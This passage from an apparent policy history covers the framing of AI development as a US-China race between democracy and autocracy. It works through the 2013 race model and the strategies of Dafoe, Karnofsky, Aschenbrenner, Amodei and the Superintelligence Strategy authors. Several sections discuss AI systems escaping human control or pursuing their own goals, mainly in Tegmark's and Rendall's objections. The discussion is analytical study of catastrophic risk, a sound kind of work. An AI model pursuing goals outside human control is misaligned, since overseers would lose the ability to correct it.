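The chip export controls were the strongest policy of the period and had the least to do with political systems. Officials justified them mainly by the claim that the United States was in an AI race with China, with surveillance as a supporting reason. The United States imposed the controls alone. Japan and the Netherlands, whose companies make much of the world's chip-making equipment, agreed to similar limits only in 2023. Policies based on democratic values were mostly statements and voluntary codes.

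### The commission and other causes

Biden described a contest between political systems before the commission adopted that framing in October 2020. As a candidate, he wrote an essay for Foreign Affairs in early 2020 that promised a summit of democracies in his first year in office and warned against letting China and Russia write the rules of the digital age. On 19 February 2021, ten days before the commission's final report, he told the Munich Security Conference that the world had to choose between those who thought autocracy was the best way forward and those who understood that democracy was essential. He also called for rules on AI.

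Sullivan's views also predated the commission's first interim report. In a Foreign Affairs essay published three months earlier, in 2019, he and Kurt Campbell, later Biden's chief adviser on Asia, suggested that China's combination of authoritarian capitalism and digital surveillance "may prove more durable and attractive than Marxism".

The pandemic sharpened Biden's version of the framing in particular. Chinese officials pointed to their low death toll as proof of a superior system while the United States struggled to distribute masks. After the attack on the Capitol in January 2021, whether American democracy worked became a practical question. The pandemic also led to a chip shortage that closed car factories, which made subsidies for chip plants popular in both parties. Congress had authorised those subsidies by January 2021, before the commission's final report, and funded them in August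 2022. These events explain why officials were ready to see a contest between democracy and autocracy, but not why they tied it to AI.

Restrictions on chips also began earlier. From 2018, the Trump administration pressed the Dutch government to block sales of the most advanced chip-making machines to China, and in 2020 it cut off Huawei from chips made with American technology.

The commission still had some effect. Jason Matheny moved from the commission to a senior White House post on technology and national security in March 2021, so one of its members was working there when officials made these decisions. The commission also gave the administration a long list of bipartisan proposals. Sullivan gave one of his main speeches on technology at its July 2021 summit and another at an event hosted by the project that Schmidt founded to carry on the commission's work. The commission's report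 was also the most complete statement of the framing that officials could cite. The commission probably did more to connect the claims to AI and keep them in circulation than to persuade anyone, since the people who mattered most already agreed.

### Federal wording in 2025 and 2026

After Trump returned to office in January 2025, the race claim survived best. An order from his first week, the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, sets the goal of "global artificial intelligence (AI) dominance", and the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends it to "dominance across many domains". A trace of the stakes claim remains in an order on exports, reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), which seeks the worldwide adoption of American AI "standards,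 and governance models". These passages refer to other countries as "allies" and "adversaries", where Biden's officials would often have written "democracies" and "autocracies". The affinity claim lasted longer in speeches. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes Vice President JD Vance telling a summit in Paris that "some authoritarian regimes" had stolen AI and used it for surveillance and propaganda, in a speech that mainly attacked regulation. By June 2026, the aim in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) was to remain "the global leader in AI innovation", much as it had been in Trump's order of February 2019.

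## How safety strategists took up the framing, 2018–2022

Like officials in Washington, safety strategists worried about a race to build AI. These researchers, funders and AI company leaders, who plan how to avoid catastrophe from advanced AI, had studied such a race since at least 2013. They feared that competitors in a hurry would build an AI nobody could control, which would be a disaster no matter who built it first. Those who later adopted the democracy-versus-autocracy framing had to weigh that disaster against the danger of an autocracy winning.

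### The 2013 race model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined several teams competing to build the first true AI. They worked at or with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which later published Ding's study of China. They assumed that the first AI would be extremely powerful, a strong version of the race claim, and that a careless team could cause a disaster. The model works as follows:

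1. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ. It chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety).
2. The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds its AI first. Precautions therefore slow a team down.
3. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
4. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the "enmity" between teams.

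Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Each extra win is worth *s* × *e*, the difference between having a successful AI and watching a rival have one. But the team would have won anyway 1/*n* of the time, and in those cases the cut adds ε to the chance of disaster. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

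*se*/μ = 1/*n*, so *s* = μ/(*en*).

If μ is at least *en*, every team chooses total safety. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(*en*). With μ set at 1, the formula gives these results:

| | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Two teams | 50% | 0% |
| Five teams | 80% | 60% |

In this model, more hostility between teams always raises the risk, and adding teams usually does too. Armstrong and colleagues found an exception when each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams skimp on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has more rivals, so adding teams can make the race safer if capability matters enough.

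They were also surprised to find that information increases the risk. If every team knows the others' capabilities, the risk of disaster for two fully hostile teams in the table rises from 50% to about 67%. The leading team then sets its safety level at its lead divided by enmity. With a lead of 0.4 and enmity of 0.5, it chooses a safety level of 0.8, which leaves a 20% chance of disaster. If enmity rises to 0.8, the same lead gives a safety level of only 0.5, and the chance of disaster rises to 50%.

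The model leaves out a lot. On the LessWrong page *AI arms race*, a reader objected that an AI may have to be fairly safe to work in the real world, which would limit how far a team could skimp on safety. Another suggestion was to add a government regulator to the model.

The teams have no political system either. They could be companies, universities or countries, and two democracies that distrusted each other would run the same risk as a democracy and an autocracy. EA Forum's *AI race* adds that a race between governments could make war between great powers more likely than a race between firms would. Armstrong and colleagues wanted to reduce enmity by building trust between nations, sharing discoveries and merging projects.

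### What the stakes claim adds

A rival's form of government can affect enmity in this model. If a Chinese lead would change the kind of government other people live under, an American has reason to value a Chinese success well below an American one.

The following numbers are invented for illustration. Our side's win has a value of 1, the rival's win *v* and a disaster 0, so *v* = 1 − *e*. Going slowly brings a 10% chance of disaster and, if there is no disaster, a 50% chance that our side wins. Going fast raises these chances to 20% and 70%.

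- Slow: 0.9 × (0.5 + 0.5*v*) = 0.45 + 0.45*v*
- Fast: 0.8 × (0.7 + 0.3*v*) = 0.56 + 0.24*v*

Two people who agree on every probability can still choose opposite policies, because racing looks better only if *v* is below about 0.52. Someone who thinks the rival would run the world nearly as well, and sets *v* at 0.9, gets 0.86 for going slowly and 0.78 for racing. Someone who expects a lasting tyranny, and sets *v* at 0.1, gets 0.50 for going slowly and 0.58 for racing.

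The chance of disaster matters as much as the rival's government. If racing raised that chance to 30%, it would look better only if *v* were below about 0.17. At 40%, it would look better only to someone who thought a rival's victory was worse than the disaster.

The rival can make the same calculation. If both sides speed up, they may return to even odds of winning while the chance of disaster stays at 20%. Each side's result is then 0.40 + 0.40*v*, which is worse than if both had gone slowly.

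It is hard to know what *v* should be. A later essay, Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, suggests that a ruler's present conduct may be a poor guide to it. The essay argues that Xi Jinping put Uighurs in camps because he feared a revolt, and that nobody could revolt against a ruler who controlled a sufficiently powerful AI. But some rulers persecute people out of conviction, and it would be very bad if such a ruler could not be overthrown.

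### Dafoe's research agenda

In *AI Governance*, Dafoe (2018) added forms of government to the safety strategists' list of problems. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, directed the Centre for the Governance of AI at the Future of Humanity Institute. He said the centre had almost a dozen people in an interview with 80,000 Hours, *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*. He had already told a 2017 conference of effective altruists, who try to use evidence to do the most good, that AI "grand strategy" needed urgent research, according to the transcript of his talk.

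Dafoe named four sources of catastrophic risk:

- "Robust totalitarianism", in which AI helps rulers hold power permanently.
- War between great powers.
- Powerful AI systems whose goals do not match human values.
- A gradual loss of values as everyone adapts to competition.

Dafoe's "robust totalitarianism" is the most extreme version of the claim that AI has an affinity with autocracy. He imagined governments combining lie detection, sensors, social manipulation and autonomous weapons. Dictators have historically needed officers and soldiers willing to repress people, and autonomous weapons might remove that check. Nicholas Wright had published a similar argument about surveillance a month before Dafoe published his. Dafoe's first draft dates from July 2017, though he may have added these passages later.

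Dafoe warned that AI could make democracies themselves "vulnerable to totalitarian backsliding", whereas many officials treated totalitarianism mainly as a foreign problem. He also thought AI might strengthen citizens, for example by helping an American arrange to vote for a third party only if 40% of the electorate did the same.

Dafoe asked how much it matters whether the leader in AI is in a particular country, such as the United States or China, or "is governed in a particular way (e.g. transparently, by scientists)". His example of good government did not mention democracy. The commission gave a confident answer to his question in 2021.

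Dafoe also asked whether alliances could help leading states stay ahead, and whether one side could escape the race by forming "a winning or encompassing coalition". The idea resembles Dario Amodei's 2024 entente strategy, in which democracies would gain a decisive lead and then share the benefits. Dafoe especially thanks Amodei, among others, in his acknowledgements. This shows that Amodei contributed to thinking about these problems in 2018, but not who first thought of a coalition.

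Other parts of the agenda fit poorly with the idea of a contest between blocs. Dafoe listed democracy, along with safety, among the things competitors might sacrifice to get ahead. He described relations between China and the West as fairly cooperative compared with those between rivals in earlier arms races. He also considered several kinds of international agency, from one that would set safety standards to one that would itself control the most dangerous AI.

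Dafoe also questioned whether a large lead makes a race safer. The 2013 model implies that it does, at least when everyone can see the lead, but he cited an economic model in which competition is fiercest when the racers are far apart.

### Warnings about race talk

Some safety researchers thought that talking about a race was itself dangerous. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, both at Cambridge, distinguished the harms of race rhetoric from those of an actual race. The rhetoric can make caution look like weakness even if nobody is racing, while a real race can also encourage developers to cut corners on safety and governance, and make conflict more likely. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh also considered what could go wrong if somebody won. Their paper is dated November 2017, the month of Eric Schmidt's "Sputnik" speech, and shared its conference's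 award for best paper.

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh accepted that the race rhetoric had some basis in fact, since companies were competing for a small number of researchers and China had announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI. But belief in a race can also help to start one, as the exchange between the Pentagon, with its third offset strategy, and China's military planners suggests. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh hoped for a way of describing AI that would encourage collaboration.

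They had no ready substitute. In slides, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019) described an ideal world in which countries developed artificial general intelligence together and convinced everyone that they would share its benefits. The slides end with discussion questions, including "Alternatives to an 'arms race' framing?" and what arrangement would be "good enough".

In November 2018, Remco Zwetsloot, Helen Toner and Jeffrey Ding criticised the arms-race image in their *Foreign Affairs* article "Beyond the AI Arms Race". They argued that AI is a general-purpose technology with many civilian uses, so one country's progress is not automatically another's loss. Chinese and American companies and researchers also depended on each other. Zero-sum thinking, they argued, could therefore damage American research and make it harder to cooperate on safety.

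These criticisms apply mostly to the race claim and don't challenge the affinity claim. Ding's own remark about "robust authoritarianism" shows that a person can reject the arms-race image and still fear what a dictator would do with AI.

Hagendorff (2019), in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, agreed that race rhetoric encourages recklessness and makes precautions less likely, but he thought the warnings came too late because an AI race had "long since established itself" in practice. In his view, the race could become a cooperative project only if people stopped dividing the world into an in-group and an out-group. The democracy-versus-autocracy framing divides the world in this way, though it at least allows a country to change groups by changing its government.

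Zwetsloot, Toner and Ding saw shared research as a reason for restraint, but General Joseph Dunford, in his complaint about Google in March 2019, saw it as how American work would reach the Chinese army. Both views may be right, because a joint laboratory can make AI safer and also train people who later design missiles.

In a later reply, published in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps argues that faster development could be more stable than slower development. Governments are uncertain about each other's capabilities in the period before general AI arrives, and shortening that period might give them fewer chances to misjudge each other. The 2013 model offers little support for this, since its teams become less careful when they know more. But the model does not include the possibility that a government starts a war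 because it has guessed wrong.

McInerney (2024) notes in *Yellow Techno-Peril* that talk of an American-Chinese AI arms race became more prominent over the following years despite these warnings. McInerney's own objection is to the anti-Chinese racial rhetoric throughout this talk, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to criticise the Chinese government without encouraging hostility towards Chinese people.

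### Open Philanthropy and the Georgetown center

In January 2019 Open Philanthropy, a foundation that counted advanced AI among the main catastrophic risks it wanted to reduce, gave Georgetown University $55 million over five years to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The think tank would advise policymakers on technology and national security, beginning with AI. Its founding director, Jason Matheny, also sat on the National Security Commission on AI.

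Matheny had worked on both extinction risk and national security. He had worked at Oxford and published an article in 2007 on reducing the risk of human extinction. He then joined IARPA, which funds ambitious research for the US intelligence agencies, and ran it from 2015 to 2018. After working at Georgetown, he joined the White House in March 2021 and became head of RAND in 2022.

CSET soon used the framing in its work, including its 2020 study of American allies. The money, Matheny's two positions and that study show that people worried about catastrophic AI risk were directly connected to the commission, and that an institution they funded promoted the coalition claim.

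Open Philanthropy's grants don't prove that it paid for the framing or wanted it. *GovAI Annual Report 2018* (Dafoe, 2018) lists the foundation among the funders of Dafoe's centre, which treated the stakes claim as an open question. Toner and Zwetsloot also joined CSET soon after they criticised the arms-race image. A foundation that wanted to promote a contest with China would be unlikely to have chosen all these people.

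They also do not prove that Matheny brought the framing to the commission. His years at IARPA are enough to explain why Senator Richard Burr, who chaired the committee that oversees the intelligence agencies, nominated him. Matheny's proposals in the May 2020 podcast interview were mostly practical. Trump's 2017 security strategy, Wright's article and Pence's speech all predate CSET. To show that Matheny introduced the language of competing political systems, a historian would need drafts or correspondence in which he did so.

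In a rival account, companies bear more of the responsibility. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, based on a paper Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, describes how the technology industry promoted the contest with China. The commission's membership fits that account at least as well, because it included four executives from large cloud companies and only one director of a centre that Open Philanthropy had funded.

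### The 2020 submission to the commission

Other safety groups tried to influence the commission from outside. On 30 September 2020, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, the Future of Life Institute and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence sent it their *Comments on the National Security Implications of Artificial Intelligence and Associated Technologies*. They told the commissioners that great-power competition "cannot be the sole focus" of American security thinking about AI.

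The groups cited the 2013 race model when they warned that deploying AI too early could compromise safety. They also worried about "flash wars", in which automated systems escalate a conflict before people can stop it. They wanted emergency lines of communication with rivals and human oversight of AI that controls nuclear and other highly destructive weapons. They asked for regular talks on AI safety with competitors as well as allies, and cited as a precedent the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War had met.

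But the three groups accepted much of the commission's position. They agreed that the United States should try to keep its military and commercial edge in AI. They wrote that authoritarian governments, "most notably in China", were using AI to stifle dissent. They even argued for cooperation on competitive grounds, warning that the United States would lose influence to China and Russia if it neglected countries outside its alliances.

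They made two arguments against building policy around a permanent contest. The first was that an open society can damage itself by shutting out too many foreign students, investors and ideas. The second was that rivalries change. Most analysts had failed to predict the collapse of the Soviet Union, so the United States should plan for better relations with China or Russia, and also for a quarrel with some of its own allies.

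In their 2019 interim report, which the groups quoted, the commissioners had already partly addressed this concern. They acknowledged a tension between speed and reliability but said that technical hurdles must not become "excuses for inaction". They also called it an ethical imperative to field AI that was safe and reliable and could reduce civilian casualties. That argument is fair for a system that works, but the groups worried that officials under pressure to move quickly would convince themselves that a system worked when it did not.

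The commission adopted the framing in its October 2020 report, only weeks after the submission, so the submission can't have had much effect on that choice. The final report's proposals on dialogue with China and human control of nuclear weapons do match what the groups had asked for, but others had asked for them too.

### Karnofsky's two frames

In September 2021, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder and then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, set out the disagreement among safety strategists on his blog, Cold Takes. His post *How to make the best of the most important century?* described two "frames" for thinking about AI that could transform science and the economy.

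| | Caution | Competition |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | How carefully do people develop the AI? | Who develops it first? |
| Main fear | Misaligned AI, or a reckless struggle between powers | The wrong government, company or people in charge |
| Typical policies | Slow down, build trust between major powers | Speed up a favoured country or laboratory |

In the competition frame, Karnofsky asked whether the leading governments would be "authoritarian regimes". He took the stakes claim seriously for reasons that went well beyond ordinary geopolitics. He thought advanced technology could make a civilisation extremely stable, so a totalitarian government that took power at the right moment might hold power permanently, even across much of the galaxy.

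Even so, he ranked misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues its own goals, as generally the worst outcome, followed by conflict between powers armed with advanced AI. He noted in a footnote that such a conflict could be worse than misaligned AI if it gave power to people who deliberately inflict suffering. That would make *v* negative in the illustration above. Armstrong and colleagues had left such extreme enmity out of their model.

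Karnofsky feared that people would overrate competition because helping good people beat bad people is more exciting than helping everyone avoid an impersonal accident, because people tend to be too sure who the good ones are, and because speeding up an AI lab can make money. His doubts extended to democracies. When he asked which governments were least likely to use advanced technology to entrench one group's power, he wrote that there were none he felt "great about".

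He put "serious weight" on both frames and was unsure which mattered more. Much depended on how hard it would be to align AI, and he had no settled view on that. An informal survey had gone to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, and respondents' estimates of the chance that alignment problems would drastically reduce the value of the future ranged from below 5% to above 95%. These differences matter because, as the illustration shows, a modest change in the chance of disaster can reverse the choice between going slowly and going fast.

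Karnofsky also explained how a cautious person might end up racing. If one country gained a clear lead, it could then slow down and make its AI safe. Many safety strategists could accept this argument without caring much about democracy, since it applies to any careful country in the lead. The stakes claim then gives a reason to prefer a particular country in that position.

The strategy is weakest when the leader is supposed to slow down, because a government that has told voters for years that a rival's victory would be intolerable will find it hard to stop while the rival is still competing. Under the 2013 formula, if hostility doubles, a country needs twice the lead to take the same precautions.

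### *The New Fire*

In *The New Fire* (2022), Ben Buchanan and Andrew Imbrie made the fullest case from this circle for a democratic strategy on AI. They sorted people into three groups by their attitude to AI: "evangelists" who stress its benefits, "warriors" who want it for national defence, and "Cassandras" who warn of its dangers. Both had worked at CSET, where Imbrie was lead author on the 2020 study of allies. Buchanan later became the Biden White House's special adviser on AI.

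They covered a broader subject than safety strategists usually did, discussing hacking, disinformation and autonomous weapons as well as how AI systems fail. They treated loss of control as one of several dangers, connected by the theme of democracy's survival.

Buchanan and Imbrie accepted the stakes and coalition claims. They also took the affinity claim seriously, but denied that AI must favour autocracies. Autocrats hope that AI will centralise control at home and give them an advantage in war, and democracies can look slow and divided beside them. But Buchanan and Imbrie argued that democracies could make AI work for them if they acted together and used their strengths, such as their hold on the supply of advanced chips.

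Their strategy offers some protection against a reckless race, because the number of competing teams falls if democracies pool their work. In the 2013 model, going from five fully hostile teams to two cuts the chance of disaster from 80% to 50%. But the risk in that model doesn't depend on whether the teams are democratic, and a merger that included Beijing would reduce the number of teams further.

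## The framing in AI safety strategy since 2023

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, AI company leaders also began to argue that democracies should lead in AI. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied six Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024 with 21 witnesses, most of them from the technology industry. Leach found that the witnesses told stories about AI that made some kinds of regulation look infeasible and others anti-American.

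Between June 2024 and March 2025, a former OpenAI researcher, the heads of two AI companies and a group that included Eric Schmidt each published a strategy. Most of them had in mind superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly every mental task. The commission had set such systems aside in 2019 to concentrate on the AI of the day. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, call the view behind these strategies the "dominance doctrine". It has three steps:

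1. AI learns to do AI research. Progress speeds up, and even a small lead grows until nobody can catch up.
2. The leader uses its AI to develop weapons and defences that make a rival's forces useless, perhaps including its nuclear forces.
3. The leader can then stop every other AI project and keep its position indefinitely.

The dominance doctrine is the strongest form of the race claim because it holds that a country that falls behind never catches up. The commission expected the leader in AI to gain wealth, military strength and influence, and it wanted American chips to stay at least two generations ahead of China's, but a country two generations behind can still catch up.

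The doctrine also assumes that the leader can control what it builds, which has nothing to do with China. Amadori and colleagues contrast the doctrine with an "extinction doctrine", whose supporters expect AI to advance just as fast but think that nobody will control it, so the winner's form of government hardly matters to them.

### Aschenbrenner and the free world

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on controlling advanced AI at OpenAI until the company dismissed him in April 2024. Two months later he published a book-length series of essays online. His argument about China is mainly in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. Together with the forum post *Summary of Situational Awareness*, it gives these steps:

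1. AI as good as human researchers is plausible by 2027.
2. It speeds up AI research so much that superintelligence follows about a year later.
3. Superintelligence brings a decisive military advantage, even over a country with nuclear weapons.
4. China can still win, in part by stealing the American companies' work.
5. A Chinese victory might lead to a stable totalitarian regime over the whole world.
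6. The United States and its allies must therefore get there first and then offer China a deal.

The first half of the argument relies on the race claim, and the affinity and stakes claims both appear in the fifth step. Aschenbrenner thought that a dictator with robot soldiers and police would no longer have to rely on people who might refuse orders, an idea Allan Dafoe had suggested in 2018. He also made the coalition claim, proposing that democracies pool their resources as Britain and the United States did to build the atomic bomb. In an interview quoted in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, he said that "whether liberal democracy survives" was at stake.

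The deal he proposed was generous to Beijing. Amadori and colleagues quote him offering China noninterference in its affairs and a share of the peaceful benefits if it gave up the race. China would therefore still be under one-party rule even if the free world prevailed. He wanted to stop the Chinese system from spreading, which is a narrower aim than his chapter's title suggests.

Aschenbrenner also used an argument that Holden Karnofsky had described in 2021, that a country with a comfortable lead could slow down and make its AI safe. Aschenbrenner thought a two-month lead would not be enough, so he also called for building as quickly as possible and tightening security at the AI companies.

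*Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Aschenbrenner's story helps create the dangerous world it describes. It draws on the political scientist Nathan Sears, who argued that governments failed to remove the great threats of the 20th century because they treated those threats as national defence problems rather than as dangers to everyone. Aschenbrenner could reply that silence doesn't help if China is going to build superintelligence anyway. He would need evidence about what China is doing, which his critics soon examined.

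### Altman's two futures

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, used the framing in a Washington Post article on 25 July 2024, writing that the world had to choose between two futures. In one, the United States and allied nations spread AI's benefits and open access to it. In the other, governments or movements "that don't share our values" use it "to cement and expand their power" (quoted in Losey, *The Future of AI*, 2024).

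Altman's argument goes from race to stakes to coalition. Fudzilla's *Democratic AI needs to be ready for Authoritarian AI* (2024) reports that he cited Putin's remark about ruling the world and China's aim to lead by 2030. He then claimed that authoritarian leaders would use AI to strengthen their hold, and, as Axios (2024) reported, called for a "U.S.-led global coalition" to make sure the democratic vision won. Ma (2024), in *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure 'democratic AI'*, describes the article as a list of steps for government and business. There were four:

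- Better security, so that, in words that *A democratic vision for artificial intelligence must prevail over an authoritarian one* reproduces, "our coalition maintains the lead".
- More data centres and power plants, built by government and companies together.
- A commercial diplomacy policy for AI.
- New international norms for developing and using it.

All four claims appear much as they do in the opening letter of the commission's report. But the evidence is thin even for a newspaper column. By 2024, Putin's remark was almost seven years old, and Russia had no AI company that could compete with OpenAI. The second step would also have helped OpenAI, which needed data centres more than almost anyone.

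Altman's choice between two futures leaves out a democracy that misuses AI, a company that grows too powerful for any government, and an AI that nobody controls. His last step could cover some of these cases. Of the four strategies, his is closest to the commission's.

### The entente strategy

Dario Amodei had worked at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. In October 2024 he published an essay called *Machines of Loving Grace*, most of which is about curing diseases and ending poverty. In a section on peace and government he proposed an "entente strategy":

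1. A coalition of democracies gains a clear advantage in powerful AI. It secures its own supply of chips, builds quickly, and denies chips and chip-making machines to its adversaries.
2. It uses AI to achieve military superiority, which is the stick.
3. It offers a share of AI's benefits to countries that support it, which is the carrot.
4. More countries join, until even the worst adversaries would rather take the bargain than go on competing.

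Amodei accepted half of the affinity claim. He expected AI to improve the propaganda and surveillance that autocrats depend on, and saw no reason to think it would favour democracy by itself, so he argued that democracies had to make it do so. If they succeeded, the result might be an "eternal 1991" (a phrase that Amadori and colleagues quote), a lasting version of the moment when the Soviet Union collapsed and liberal democracy seemed to have won.

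Amodei's argument depends more on a coalition of democracies than any official text does. The commission's coalition would have agreed on technical standards and coordinated aid and export controls, but Amodei's would hold overwhelming military power and decide which countries shared in a technology that could cure most diseases. Its members would therefore need to settle which countries count as democracies and what happens to a member that stops being one, questions that Washington had left vague.

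The bargain resembles Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's programme for sharing civilian nuclear technology, which Amodei and Aschenbrenner both mentioned. The programme is a mixed precedent, because India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a Canadian reactor that used American heavy water.

The last step of the entente strategy assumes that adversaries will wait while their position gets worse. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) cites a 2025 warning that Chinese leaders might move against Taiwan or sabotage American projects if they believed American companies were close to human-level AI. Beijing could decide that it had one last chance to act just as a large American lead was reassuring Washington. Unlike a plain arms race, Amodei's strategy offers China something for giving up, but China would have to trust the offer when it was least able to enforce it.

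### Deterrence in Superintelligence Strategy

*Superintelligence Strategy* came out in March 2025. Its authors were Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They agreed that the first country to control superintelligence could dominate the rest, and compared its position to that of the Spanish conquistadors facing the Aztecs. But they drew the opposite conclusion from Aschenbrenner:

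1. A state that is about to gain such power threatens every other state.
2. Its rivals would rather sabotage the project than submit. They could begin with cyberattacks and go on to bomb data centres.
3. Every government knows this, so none can safely try for a monopoly.

"Superintelligence Strategy" (2025) described a standoff in which states deter rivals from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage their AI projects. It called this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The paper also recommended keeping dangerous AI and chips away from terrorists and rogue states, and making the United States more competitive, for example by producing chips at home.

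"Superintelligence Strategy" depends only on the claim that the United States and China are in a race. It warns that AI surveillance might support an "unshakable totalitarian regime", but the deterrence it proposes works the same way if Beijing threatens to sabotage an American project. In 2021, Schmidt signed a letter saying that the United States "must win" the technology competition with China. The strategy he co-wrote four years later holds that a country that comes too close to winning invites an attack.

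The plan requires governments to know how close their rivals are. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. A government might bomb a harmless data centre or miss a dangerous one. Still, the strategy gives both sides a reason not to race, which the other three texts do not.

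### Links to the commission

Schmidt, who chaired the commission, is its strongest link to these texts. Yet the strategy he co-wrote depends less than the others on the contest between political systems, which the commission put at the front of its report.

Altman cites Putin's remark alongside China's 2030 goal, a pairing American writers had used since autumn 2017. He could therefore have found it in many places besides the commission's report.

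Amodei has a documented link to RAND, the research organisation. In a note to his essay, he gave "entente strategy" as the title of a forthcoming RAND paper that set out roughly the same plan. Jason Matheny, the former commissioner, was running RAND at the time, and in 2023 he had briefly been a trustee of the body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors. The note shows that Amodei knew of RAND's work and thought it close to his own. It doesn't show that the idea began with the commission, since Amodei had been discussing related problems with Dafoe by 2018.

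Other people moved between these circles later. Tarun Chhabra, who had worked at CSET and then on technology at Biden's National Security Council, joined Anthropic in 2025 to run its national security policy. The same year Richard Fontaine of CNAS, who had helped to popularise the term "techno-democracies", became one of Anthropic's trustees. They may have influenced what Anthropic said afterwards, but the entente essay came out before either of them joined.

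No documented link connects Aschenbrenner to the commission. Safety strategists knew the idea of a decisive strategic advantage from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and Aschenbrenner came from their circle. His account of free and authoritarian powers resembles the commission's, but by 2024 that framing was common enough in the news that he could have picked it up there.

### Objections to the race

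Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and president of the Future of Life Institute, answered Amodei the same month in the LessWrong post *The Hopium Wars*. He argued that people were closer to building superintelligence than to knowing how to control it, so whoever built it first would lose control of it. This made the contest a suicide race rather than an arms race. He wanted each government, in its own interest, to stop its companies from building AI they couldn't control and to let them compete on "tool AI" made for particular jobs.

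Tegmark's argument does not dispute the affinity and stakes claims. An autocrat with superintelligence might be as terrible as Amodei feared, but Tegmark thinks no autocrat would control it for long. Amodei in effect replies that control is achievable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he wrote that the right choices can make the risks "very small". As in the earlier worked example, this disagreement alone can determine whether someone favors racing or going slowly.

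Tegmark's proposal also relies on China recognising its own interest. The Communist Party does not tolerate rivals, so it has good reason to fear a machine it can't control. But the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons and then secretly built the world's largest bioweapons programme, which is why many people want inspections rather than relying on shared interests alone.

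In *The Manhattan Trap* (December 2024), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argued more formally that the assumptions used to justify a race to superintelligence also count against one. If superintelligence brings a decisive military advantage and governments understand this, a rival has reason to attack before it loses, and both sides have reason to neglect control of the technology. A country that won would also concentrate so much power in so few hands that its own democracy might not survive.

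Katzke and Futerman concluded that governments face a trust dilemma, not a prisoner's dilemma. The invented numbers below show the difference, with 4 as a government's best outcome and 1 as its worst.

| Outcome for one government | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 4 |
| It races alone | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| It holds back alone | 1 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is better whatever the other side does. In the trust dilemma, racing alone is worse than mutual restraint because the winner may still lose control of its AI or provoke a war. Suppose a government values mutual restraint at 4, racing alone at 3, mutual racing at 2 and holding back alone at 1. If it thinks the other side will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*) and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so holding back is better whenever *p*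 is above one half. Inspections that raise *p* could therefore move a government from racing to holding back.

Someone who thinks the danger of losing control is small and the prize enormous will put the 4 back in the second row. The argument is therefore strongest against people who believe, as Aschenbrenner and Amodei do, that the advantage would be decisive and that there is a serious chance of disaster.

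In a 2025 paper, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh found little evidence that China was pursuing superintelligence for decisive power, and argued that American companies, commentators and officials had largely created the story of such a race. If he is right, the United States has been racing a country that was mostly building useful products. But Amadori and colleagues also quote him as calling it plausible that a leader in AI could one day make its advantage permanent.

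Some evidence supports the claim that China is racing to build human-level AI. The chief executive of Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, has called it the company's primary objective. A company's ambition isn't a state programme, though the distinction may not hold up in a one-party state. An American race could also lead China to start the race that supporters of the American effort had wrongly said was already under way.

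In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues still found that China did not appear bent on racing to superintelligence. They named three dangers in an American race:

- The United States might lose. At most one side can win, and nothing guarantees that it will be the one that started the race.
- The race might cause a war. Governments could give AI a role in nuclear decisions to save time, or fear that a rival's AI would soon find their submarines and make their deterrent worthless.
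- Humanity might lose control of AI altogether. They regard this danger as new, since no earlier weapon could take over from its owner.

They reported doubts about the second danger too. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence. But a government that wrongly fears a first strike may still be quick to attack in a crisis.

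The first danger complicates their case because a country can also fall behind by not racing. Their answer depends on China's restraint, which could change faster than American policy could. They recommend safety work that the United States could do alone or with China, most of which would be worth doing either way.

### Drexel's three models

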